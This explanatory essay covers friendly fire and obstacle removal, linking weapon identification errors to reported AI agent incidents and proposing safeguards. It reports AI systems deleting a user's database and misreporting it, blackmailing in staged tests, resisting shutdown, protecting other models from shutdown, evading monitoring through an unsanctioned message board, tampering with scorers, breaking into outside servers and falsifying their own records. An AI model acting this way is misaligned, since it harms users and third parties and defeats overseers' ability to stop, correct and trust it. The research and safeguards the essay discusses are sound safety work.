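The points example assumes that the drone is trying to maximise its score, but training need not produce a drone that does this. In reinforcement learning, points strengthen whatever behaviour came before them. The finished system may not represent points at all. A drone that has learned to fly towards a radar and fire may simply keep doing that.

The drone could learn to attack the tower by trial and error only if the simulator allowed it to hit the tower, it did so at least once by chance, and the vetoes then stopped. Someone building a simulator to practise attacks on missile sites would have little reason to model any of this. The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* reported suggestions that such an experiment, had it happened, would more likely have been a planned scenario than the result of machine learning.

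This objection is strong against systems that learn only by trial and error but weaker against systems that plan, because a planner can work out what destroying a tower would do without having tried it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes agents built on language models, where a user states an objective in ordinary words, the model plans how to achieve it and software carries out the plan. Such an agent can work out that a refused permission is blocking its objective without being rewarded with points. It might also have learned to respect the refusal, so the outcome depends on the goals and habits it learned in training.

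Krakovna and Kramár argued in 2023 that training leaves an agent's goals largely undetermined, because many different goals would have produced equally good behaviour in the limited set of situations it experienced. If those goals are all equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation, because shutdown is only one of many possible outcomes and ends all further reward. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad rejects the assumption that the goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal does not need a separate lesson about stealing an unattended albino snake, and today's models also apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases.

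Thorstad is right that equal likelihood is implausible for such models. But a weaker worry remains, that a system that has rarely been stopped has had little chance to learn how to respond. Thorstad accepts that including more shutdown requests in training could improve safety.

Thorstad also disputes a theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024. Thornley showed that an agent will try to stop its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects a better outcome with the button unpressed, does not care whether it has tampered with the button, and meets certain other conditions. Thorstad's counterexample is a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent may likewise prefer to continue unless asked to stop, because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful.

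Thorstad and Clark disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Clark's argument exempts an agent that learns from being overruled, and Thorstad expects many agents to learn this way unless someone shows otherwise. Thorstad's case is also strongest when humans urgently warn of an existential catastrophe, the situation he set out to examine. An unexplained veto of one missile site gives an agent much less reason to revise its plan. Thorstad acknowledges that some leading models have resisted shutdown in tests, but considers those results far too narrow to predict behaviour in a catastrophe.

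More general theorems do not settle the matter either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a well-known result that the best strategy for most possible goals avoids shutdown, since shutdown closes off every other option. It objects that the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humans lacks an extended argument. Tarsney defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, but shows that this idea is often a poor guide to what an agent will do, because many choices cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. It predicts behavior better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which a drone with a few missiles does not have.

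### Weapons that do not plan

Few weapons in service appear to work like the imagined drone. The 2003 Patriot software, for example, matched tracks against fixed criteria. It had no model of its crew and could not target them as obstacles. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, told the BBC that aircraft designers deal with the danger by "always including a second computer" programmed by traditional methods, which can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange.

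That safeguard is convincing if the second computer can recognise the strange action and does not depend on anything the first can disable. The second computer might mistake an attack on a communications tower for an authorised strike unless it has the tower's position. Wright was describing aircraft control computers in general in 2023, so the remark cannot establish how every later weapon works.

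Military research is moving towards systems that learn. Robinson and Bridgewater reported that Hamilton was working on flight-testing robot F-16s that can dogfight. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose author works within the Air Force, continues this kind of research. A system that can learn to manoeuvre is still far from able to plan around an operator. If developers freeze a weapon's software before delivery, it cannot learn new behaviour in the field, but it can carry over any behaviour it learned in the simulator.

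Software agents meet more of the argument's conditions. They make plans, and their instructions often describe the people and rules that limit them. An agent with administrator rights on a company's servers may also be able to change logs, permissions and stop controls with the same commands it uses for ordinary work.

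## AI agents that damaged or opposed their own operators, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, AI agents have deleted their users' data, blackmailed fictional employers in staged tests and, in July 2026, taken over computers belonging to the company testing them. Whether a case counts as misidentification or obstacle removal depends on what the agent took its target to be. Language-model agents leave more evidence of how they interpreted a target than a Patriot battery does, because many write out their reasoning as they work. The written reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, but investigators can compare it with what the agent did.

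### Coding agents with too much access

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database and then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. The agent's explanation, that it had panicked on seeing an empty query result, suggests a false belief about the state of the database, though a language model's account of its past behaviour is weak evidence. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Lemkin's instruction had not removed the agent's technical ability to change the live data.

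A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, led to a dispute. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. According to that report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

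Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. Gizmodo quotes the company calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions.

The two accounts are compatible. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but here it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have deleted the same system, but its explanation doesn't cover why the agent chose deletion or whether an engineer would have done so. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This makes sense on either account,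 because a second person could have refused the deletion whatever the agent's reason.

Neither side has said what Kiro thought the environment was, and the public evidence is too thin to show whether a clear label would have prevented the outage. A label might have prevented it if Kiro mistook a live system for a disposable copy, but would have made no difference if Kiro knew that customers were using the system and considered deletion the quickest repair.

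### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the best-known staged tests in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. The study tested 16 models, according to a blog post by Willison with the same title. Each model acted as an agent with access to a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, it learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. To close off gentler options, the designers told the model that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds.

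According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Particle.news' *Anthropic's Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail* reports much lower rates for some models in adapted versions of the test, with 12 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and 1 per cent for o4-mini.

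The models had correctly identified the executive, so this was obstacle removal. daily.dev's *Anthropic study* reports that they acknowledged breaking ethical rules but went ahead, and that simple safety instructions failed to prevent the behaviour. Fortune (2025) describes a deliberately extreme variant in which a model could kill the executive by cancelling an emergency alert. This is close to Colonel Hamilton's imagined drone, except that real models made the choice, in a fictional setting.

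The high rates show what these models did when they had a motive, a means of pressure and no honest alternative that seemed likely to work. They are weak evidence of how often an agent in an ordinary office would face such a situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's scenarios as fictional ethical dilemmas in which models "sometimes" behaved very badly.

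Newer models do far better on the same test. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on it, which Anthropic credits to new training. But the scenarios are now public. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two of them, blackmail and corporate espionage, the models did not take the harmful action even under ordinary prompting. The paper concluded that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios.

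*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes new scenarios in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. A score of zero on the blackmail test is therefore weak evidence that an agent is loyal in general.

### Orders to shut down

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested obstacle removal more directly by ordering agents to stop in the middle of a task. They gave 13 models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

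Clearer instructions helped some models much more than others. Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), models resisted more often when the command to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is worrying because deployers would normally put such a rule in the system prompt.

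The main objection is that the instructions were ambiguous. The user had set a task and then issued an order that made it impossible to finish, without saying which came first. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a stricter measure on which anything except immediate compliance counted as failure:

| What the user told the model | Immediate compliance in 1,000 trials |
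|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |

The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance to shutdown in o3 and o4-mini across 500 trials. If no failures occur in 500 trials, the true failure rate is probably below 0.6 per cent, and for 1,000 trials the limit is 0.3 per cent. All three models complied every time when the order to shut down came only after they had finished their task.

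These results weigh heavily against the idea that the models had a strong drive to survive. They are less reassuring about obstacle removal, which does not require such a drive. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is treating the shutdown as an obstacle to the task. A critic commenting on the post similarly argued that clear instructions can fix each case designers foresee but leave the reasoning that produced the resistance in place. One person who replied accepted that the models were protecting a particular task but saw no sign that they had a general urge to preserve themselves.

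Some of the resistance may also have been misidentification, in which the model mistook a real shutdown order for a trick and ignored it without meaning to defy anyone. In a third of the episodes where Gemini failed to comply at once, its reasoning mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The share was 89 per cent among the rarer failures that came after an explicit warning.

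### Genuine and forged orders to stop

The newest shutdown tests separate these two explanations better by letting the agent check who sent the order. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted an order to stop into recorded sessions of agents at work and gave the agent a tool for verifying the sender's digital signature. Their 63,000 tests covered seven models, six wordings of the order and three sources of tasks. The models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on a set of software repairs, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line jobs and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' sessions.

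Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature tool. In a third set, they planted orders to stop in files and query results that the agent read during its work. An agent should ignore those, since anyone able to edit a file could have written them. The results for the command-line jobs show how hard it is to get both right:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Wrongly obeyed a planted order |
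|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A signature lets an agent check who sent an order, much as an IFF reply identifies an aircraft as friendly. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of unsigned orders but complied with almost every order it could check, which suggests that doubt about the sender explained most of its failures to comply. Gemini was quick to stop with or without the check, and a planted order stopped it in four out of five runs. The check made no clear difference for DeepSeek on these jobs, though it helped considerably on the software repairs.

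The signature-checking tool helped only if the agent used it. In 39 per cent of the failures on the command-line jobs, the agent said the order looked suspicious. Most of these cases involved Qwen, and few of the agents had checked the signature. Similarly, the Patriot operators of 2003 could have pressed a tab to see their target's speed before the missiles launched.

Other failures look like a mild form of obstacle removal. In roughly a quarter to a third of them, depending on the source of the tasks, the agent said that the task came first or was nearly finished. When told that it had used 95 per cent of its computing budget and must stop, Kimi answered, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In all three settings, agents resisted least when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This fits the argument about incentives, because an agent loses nothing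 by stopping work that nobody wants.

Some agents confirmed that an order was genuine and still did not stop. The published percentages imply that this happened in about 300 of the 63,000 tests, or one in 200. A few of those agents may have meant to comply, since nearly a fifth of all failures in the developers' sessions were cases where the agent agreed to stop but chose the response for "postpone". Many agents gave no reason, and an AI model sorted the reasons others gave, so the split between agents that doubted the order and agents that defied it is approximate.

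These tests measure whether an agent keeps working, which is less serious than attacking whoever gave the order. In the two benchmark settings, the models did not run their commands because they were replying to a recording. The 2025 maths test came closer to sabotage because a model could answer more problems only by preventing or avoiding its shutdown.

### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 AI agents damaged their own developer's systems in an unstaged incident. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the independent AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through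 an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took part in METR's investigation.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents ran commands on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, an outside company, and obtained limited private data. The agents also affected OpenAI's own systems. On 4 July, before the attack, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service that supplies software packages. By 19 July, agents had full administrator access to a cluster of linked computers that supported the virtual machines OpenAI uses in its research. OpenAI reports no effect on customers' data or its products.

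The agents also falsified part of the account of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the evaluation transcripts that METR examined. All the examples METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Developers use evaluations to learn what a model does, so even a minor falsification directly harms oversight.

The agents caused the outage of 4 July by overloading the service while using it for their own purposes. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they misidentified the service or saw it as an obstacle to remove. An agent can evidently harm its own side just by giving no weight to the side effects of its work.

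### The scorer as an obstacle

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into in the required way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

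The agents soon had the answers the tasks asked for, but they had cheated to get them and believed the automatic scorer would check their method. They set out to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping fellow agents. For about 60, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer.

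This is the clearest real example of obstacle removal so far. The agents knew what the scorer was and that Hugging Face lay outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Labeling either one correctly would not have changed what the agents did, because they already had that information.

The attack continued because the agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's version of the scorer checked how they had obtained their answers. They could have submitted those answers days earlier, and their work on the scorer did not improve their scores. Had they known this, many would probably have stopped the attack, although they would still have cheated.

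Agents also mistook one another's messages for permission. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. In the 1994 helicopter shootdown, the lead pilot similarly took his wingman's "tally two" as agreement about what the aircraft were. The agents developed their own veto system, in which one proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. This was management by exception with no human involved, and it failed for the familiar reason that silence was treated as consent.

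Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a proposal to email a researcher from a hijacked account. But of 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. That figure does not describe agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and those that found the board were mostly ones already looking for a way to cheat.

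There is little evidence that the agents saw people as obstacles. Their written plans to falsify records concerned the automatic scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive humans. It also found no agent that tried to warn a human. Between three and six considered it, and their stated reasons for not doing so included that it was not their task and that they had nobody to tell.

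AI agents' tendency to help other agents may matter more for oversight in future. Fortune (2026) reports University of California experiments in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and did so more often when they had information that those models existed. A company that uses one AI model to supervise another therefore needs to test whether the supervising model will report the other.

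### What OpenAI missed

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. After the July outage, OpenAI's security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which wiped the board. But the leaders handling that response did not know the board existed or what it meant, and OpenAI restarted the evaluations. Within days, agents had set up another message board. Similarly, some of the Gettysburg's crew knew that its identification equipment was failing, but the people who had to act on it did not know.

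OpenAI had software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well the software works, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

The evaluations also lacked protections that OpenAI applies to its public products. Adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The July events are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary user's agent will misbehave, though they better indicate what capable agents may do when developers test them with fewer protections.

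Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points to training as another cause, since it may have reinforced some of the behaviour. OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to touch, and were rewarded for it. This suggests the agents had partly learned from training that cheating was rewarded, rather than working out from first principles that the scorer was in their way.

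METR's findings on motive have limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered, and the two organisations agreed on the questions. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, though agents based on that model made up about 5 per cent of those in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but could not rule it out. The broad picture is still reliable, since OpenAI's separate report agrees with it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents and that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

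### From software agents to weapons

None of these agents controlled a weapon, and the only people they set out to harm were fictional. Their rates of misbehaviour ranged from zero to 96 per cent depending on the model, the wording and the setting, so they cannot be applied to a drone or a missile battery. *The Law of Stop* notes that no real-world base rates exist, and that models often suspect they are being tested.

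The evidence is more relevant to a force that uses a language model to plan missions or interpret orders. An enemy would have good reason to send such a system false orders to stop. If the system accepts unsigned orders, the enemy can call off the drone. But if it requires a valid signature, a crew with an out-of-date key cannot call off its own drone, just as a missing key can keep a friendly aircraft from answering an IFF query. Suppose that ignoring a genuine order does 20 times as much harm as obeying a forged one. The drone should stop whenever the chance that the order is genuine exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. But an enemy who learned of this policy would send more forgeries, which would lower the chance that any given order is genuine.

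*The Law of Stop* points out that a model's refusal to shut down achieves nothing until some program carries out its output. This gives designers one advantage they would not have with a nervous human crew. A weapon's designers can put the power to fire in separate hardware that needs a current human authorisation, and give the model no means of changing that hardware. Replit's agent could delete live data because no such separation existed.

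Agents could also cause friendly fire through their work on a weapon during development. Armed forces use scored trials to find out how often a weapon mistakes a friend for an enemy. If a contractor asks software agents to improve a target classifier until it passes, but the sensor is not good enough to meet the standard, agents like those of July 2026 might tamper with the scorer instead. The weapon would pass its trials and later fire on friendly troops it could not recognise. Investigators would find an ordinary misidentification, and would discover the tampering only if they also examined how the weapon had passed.

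## Technical safeguards

The most basic safeguard against friendly fire is a firing threshold, the minimum probability that a target is an enemy before the system may fire. The threshold is K/(K + L), where K is the harm of killing a friend and L is the harm of letting an enemy through. When L is five times K, the threshold is one in six, or about 17 per cent.

### How much evidence a shot needs

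A threshold of 17 per cent is hard to reach when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly aircraft made about 4,000 flights for each missile that Patriot engaged, so the odds that a given track was an enemy started at about 1 to 4,000. A probability of 17 per cent means odds of about 1 to 5, so reaching the threshold requires evidence that is about 800 times more likely to come from an enemy than from a friend.

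An unanswered IFF query falls far short of this. Suppose one friend in 50 fails to answer and no enemy answers. An enemy is then 50 times as likely as a friend to stay silent, so silence raises the odds of an enemy to 1 to 80, a probability of about 1.2 per cent. A crew that fires on silence alone acts as if sparing one enemy were at least 80 times as harmful as killing a friend.

A second check, such as a camera, might flag 80 per cent of enemies as hostile but also 5 per cent of friends. If its errors are unrelated to IFF failures, a hostile flag multiplies the odds that the target is an enemy by a further 16. The table shows how the result changes with the number of friends in the area, with L kept at five times K.

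| Friends per enemy | How many times likelier from an enemy the evidence must be | Chance of an enemy after IFF silence | Chance after silence and a hostile flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 800 | 1.2% | 17% |
| 400 | 80 | 11% | 67% |
| 40 | 8 | 56% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 93% | 99.5% |

When friends outnumber enemies four to one, an object is past the threshold for firing before anyone has checked it. This is a reason to keep checking for as long as a later shot would still work.

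Software with a fixed rule for interpreting silence will be wrong in some of these conditions, so the weapon needs a current estimate of the ratio of enemy to friendly aircraft. This creates a new risk, because the estimate can go out of date. One that was right during a drone attack is dangerous an hour later, when the drones have gone and friendly jets are returning.

The threshold protects only against misidentification. Commanders also need to set K and L themselves and prevent the system from changing them, because a system that chose its own values could justify almost any shot.

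### A second sensor

The second check adds little if battle damage often causes both checks to fail. Suppose half of silent friends have damage that also makes the camera flag them as hostile. The camera then flags about 53 per cent of silent friends instead of 5 per cent. With 4,000 friends per enemy, the chance that a silent contact flagged by the camera is an enemy is 1.9 per cent, barely higher than for silence alone.

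A buyer learns little from measuring each sensor's accuracy separately, because the sensors may fail together. A more useful test is to disable one sensor in every way it fails in service and record how often the other goes wrong at the same time. The test has to include the software between the sensors and the operator, where several of the Gettysburg's checks reportedly failed together.

Waiting for a second check also lets some enemies through. The camera in this example misses one enemy in five. If a check with that miss rate had been required before every Patriot launch in 2003, the batteries would probably have let about two of the nine missiles pass.

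### How people use identification aids

Most identification equipment advises a person, so its value depends on what the person does with the advice. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post, and decided with the help of an automated aid whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

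Explaining errors is therefore a risky remedy on its own. A crew told that its computer sometimes misreads a descending aircraft may feel that it understands the fault without knowing how often it occurs.

Telling people the error rate works better. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant (2009) summarises Canadian research on a device for foot soldiers, including experiments by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands. A unit on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it.

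The researchers recorded how often participants shot enemies (hits) and how often they shot friends (false alarms). They used these two rates to calculate sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, and response bias, the general readiness to shoot. The best response bias depends on the share of enemies and how bad each kind of error is, by the same reasoning as the firing threshold. Participants whose bias differed from this best value were relying on the device too much or too little.

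Participants were poor at judging the device's reliability from experience. They relied on it according to how much they trusted it, and their trust did not closely match its accuracy. When the researchers told them its true reliability, they relied on it appropriately. A second experiment compared simulated aids that had different features of real prototypes, such as how the user activates the device. These differences changed participants' trust but generally not their reliance, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for measuring reliance from the shots participants fire.

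Two other experiments in the same programme suggest when an aid would matter most. In one, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. Those warned to expect a threat reported more hostile soldiers but were not significantly better at spotting real ones, and misjudged friends and civilians slightly more often. In the other, participants shot more friends when a friend might carry a conspicuous feature normally associated with the enemy. Allied troops with captured or unfamiliar equipment present the same problem.

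These experiments all took place in a laboratory, and the village patrol used a modified computer game. No participant was tired from hours of missile alarms or afraid of dying. The results are good evidence that people misjudge an aid's reliability when they have to infer it, but they are not enough to predict how many real incidents a better aid would prevent.

### Displays that show when equipment is faulty

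A reliability figure learned in training is no use once the equipment develops a fault, so the Canadian team tested ways of showing reliability on the device itself. Bryant reports that participants distinguished friends from enemies better when the identification symbol faded as it became less reliable. They also relied on the device more appropriately when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability than when they had to combine two displays.

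A fading display dims a label when the system behind it becomes unreliable. On a ship like the Gettysburg, it would have dimmed the "unknown" label on every contact as soon as the IFF (identification friend or foe) system began to miss friendly replies. The Navy is repairing that software, but it can fail again, and the crew on watch will need to see when it does. The fading would depend on regular self-tests against known friendly aircraft. If there are too few tests, or if the self-test breaks, the label may stay bright when it should be dim. People will also learn to ignore a display that is dim all day.

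AI classifiers make this harder because they often give a confidence score that looks like the probability a crew needs. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article in Small Wars Journal by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, describes a hypothetical system that labels a convoy of allies in unmarked vehicles as hostile with 92 per cent confidence. Ruzic wants displays to show how well such scores have matched reality, how old the sensor data is and which allies contributed to it.

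The score can be misleading even if it was accurate in testing. If the designers calibrated the classifier on equal numbers of friends and enemies, a score of 92 per cent means that an enemy is 11.5 times as likely as a friend to produce that score. In an area with 100 friends for every enemy, the chance that the image shows an enemy is then only about 10 per cent, below the one-in-six threshold. A display could correct for this automatically if somebody kept the ratio of friends to enemies up to date. Ruzic reports no trial of these displays, but the Canadian experiments give the general idea some support.

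Identification aids and displays address misidentification. They could make obstacle removal slightly more visible to a supervisor, but a deceptive system could use the same displays to mislead that supervisor.

### How much damage a system can do before someone stops it

Since no check is perfect, designers also need to limit the damage when one fails. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) defines damage potential as the harm a failing system can do before a person can correct it. It depends on the task, the surroundings and how long the failure goes uncorrected.

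The operator of a supervised weapon has to notice the problem, work out what is wrong and get an order through before the weapon can be corrected. A fully autonomous weapon may continue until it finishes or runs out of ammunition. Scharre warns that if every weapon of the same type has the same fault, many of them could fire on friendly forces at once, causing mass fratricide.

A hypothetical launcher that fires every ten seconds could launch six missiles at friendly aircraft if its crew needs a minute to recognise a mistake and stop it. Fifty launchers with the same fault could launch 300. Requiring new approval for each launcher after two shots would still allow 100. A limit on each weapon therefore needs a second rule, under which a suspected friendly-fire shot by one launcher suspends all the others running the same software. An article in Small Wars Journal similarly proposes giving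 commanders authority, settled in advance, to switch off a faulty model in the field and fall back on manual methods.

Scharre's case rests on reasoning, because autonomous weapons hardly existed in 2016. He treats a person who approves each shot as a natural fail-safe. The military record supports this only where the person has time and independent information. The Gettysburg's crew made the decision to fire both of its shots, and press reports attribute all three F-15E losses over Kuwait to one crewed aircraft. A mandatory pause after the first shot is more reliable than approval alone because it takes effect even if nobody has noticed a mistake.

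A real attack may require more shots than an ammunition limit allows. An enemy who knows that a battery must pause after four shots can send four cheap decoys first. Limits should therefore vary with the target. A battery could be allowed many shots at objects on a ballistic path, which few friendly objects follow, but only a few at anything that moves like an aircraft.

Time and area limits suit weapons that search for targets. Scharre accepts that commanders could lawfully use autonomous weapons in some restricted settings, such as attacks on military vehicles where no civilians are present. To keep friendly troops safe in these settings, the weapon's permission to attack must expire before they can arrive. If the nearest friendly column is 10 km from the search area and can travel at 40 km/h, the permission should end within 15 minutes. A permission that is too short ends before the weapon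 can attack its targets, and one based on the wrong position for the column gives no protection.

These limits restrict damage regardless of its cause, so they work against both misidentification and obstacle removal, but only if the weapon cannot extend its own permission.

### No-fire zones and defaults

A no-fire zone bars a weapon from attacking a place where its own side is known to be. The zone has to allow for position errors, movement since the last report and the reach of the weapon. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 40 km/h, its reported position may be off by 50 metres, and the weapon is dangerous out to 300 metres. The zone then needs a radius of about 1 km if the report is one minute old, and about 3.7 km if it is five minutes old.

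Zones that large would often forbid strikes that soldiers need, because troops who call for air support may be a few hundred metres from the enemy. A person must then be able to override the zone, but should need a fresh position from the troops on the ground to do so. An enemy who discovers a zone can also shelter inside it. A zone also does not protect friendly forces whose positions are missing from the system, as in the 2014 strike in Afghanistan.

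A no-fire zone can cover the operator and the communications tower to keep a drone from attacking them as obstacles to its mission. A separate lock on the weapon, storing those positions, would block its release against them even if the planning software had decided to attack. The drone could still deceive its operator without firing at anyone.

Designers should take the same care with defaults. For every setting, they should ask what the system will do if someone forgets to fill it in, a battery dies or a message never arrives. The system must never respond by acting against its own side. The GPS receiver of 2001 and the Patriot standby arrangement of 2003 both broke this rule. After any interruption, a weapon should restart with no target selected and require human approval.

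With this default, a crew whose battery restarts while ballistic missiles are arriving has to restore the automatic mode by hand and may lose the seconds it needed. A reasonable compromise is to let the weapon restore its automatic mode against ballistic missiles but never restore a previously selected target. The evidence for safe defaults comes from accidents they would have interrupted. This is weaker evidence than a trial would provide, but the reasoning is simple and the change is usually inexpensive.

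### Permissions and stop controls for AI agents

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of an ammunition limit is a narrow permission. An agent that repairs a test database should not have the password for the live one, so that it cannot delete the live data by mistake or on purpose.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes four incidents that show the uses and limits of such barriers. In three, a third party had misconfigured a test environment, which let Claude models reach the internet and gain unauthorised access to real computer systems. In the fourth, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. In all four, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure the models' capabilities.

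A properly closed network would have prevented the first three cases. In the fourth, internet access was part of the test, so only a narrower permission, such as a list of allowed sites, could have helped. Anthropic blames poor operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both explanations matter because, when someone misconfigures a barrier, only the model's own restraint is left to prevent harm.

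Permissions that are too narrow can leave an agent with more access than sensible ones would have given it. If the agent has to ask for approval every few minutes, a busy engineer may give it a full set of credentials.

Making actions reversible reduces the harm from mistakes that the permissions allow. An agent that deletes 100 records a second will destroy 30,000 in the five minutes it may take someone to notice. If "delete" instead moves the records to a store that keeps them for a day and that the agent cannot empty, the company can restore them all as long as someone notices within that day. Revealing a password, sending a message or launching a missile cannot be undone this way, so those actions need approval beforehand.

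A stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation. It should run on a machine for which the agent has no credentials, and it should cut the agent's power or network access or revoke its passwords instead of sending it a request. It also has to reach every copy of the agent and prevent restarts. An agent that cannot touch the switch does not need a reason to let a human stop it, unlike the robot in "The Off-Switch Game", which can disable its own switch.

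A stronger safeguard is permission to fire that expires unless a person renews it. Colonel Hamilton's imagined drone would then gain nothing by cutting the communications link, but an enemy could disarm the drone by jamming that link. Losing a strike is usually acceptable for a drone searching for missile sites. A ship defending itself can run a cable to its launchers, so radio jamming would not block the authorisation.

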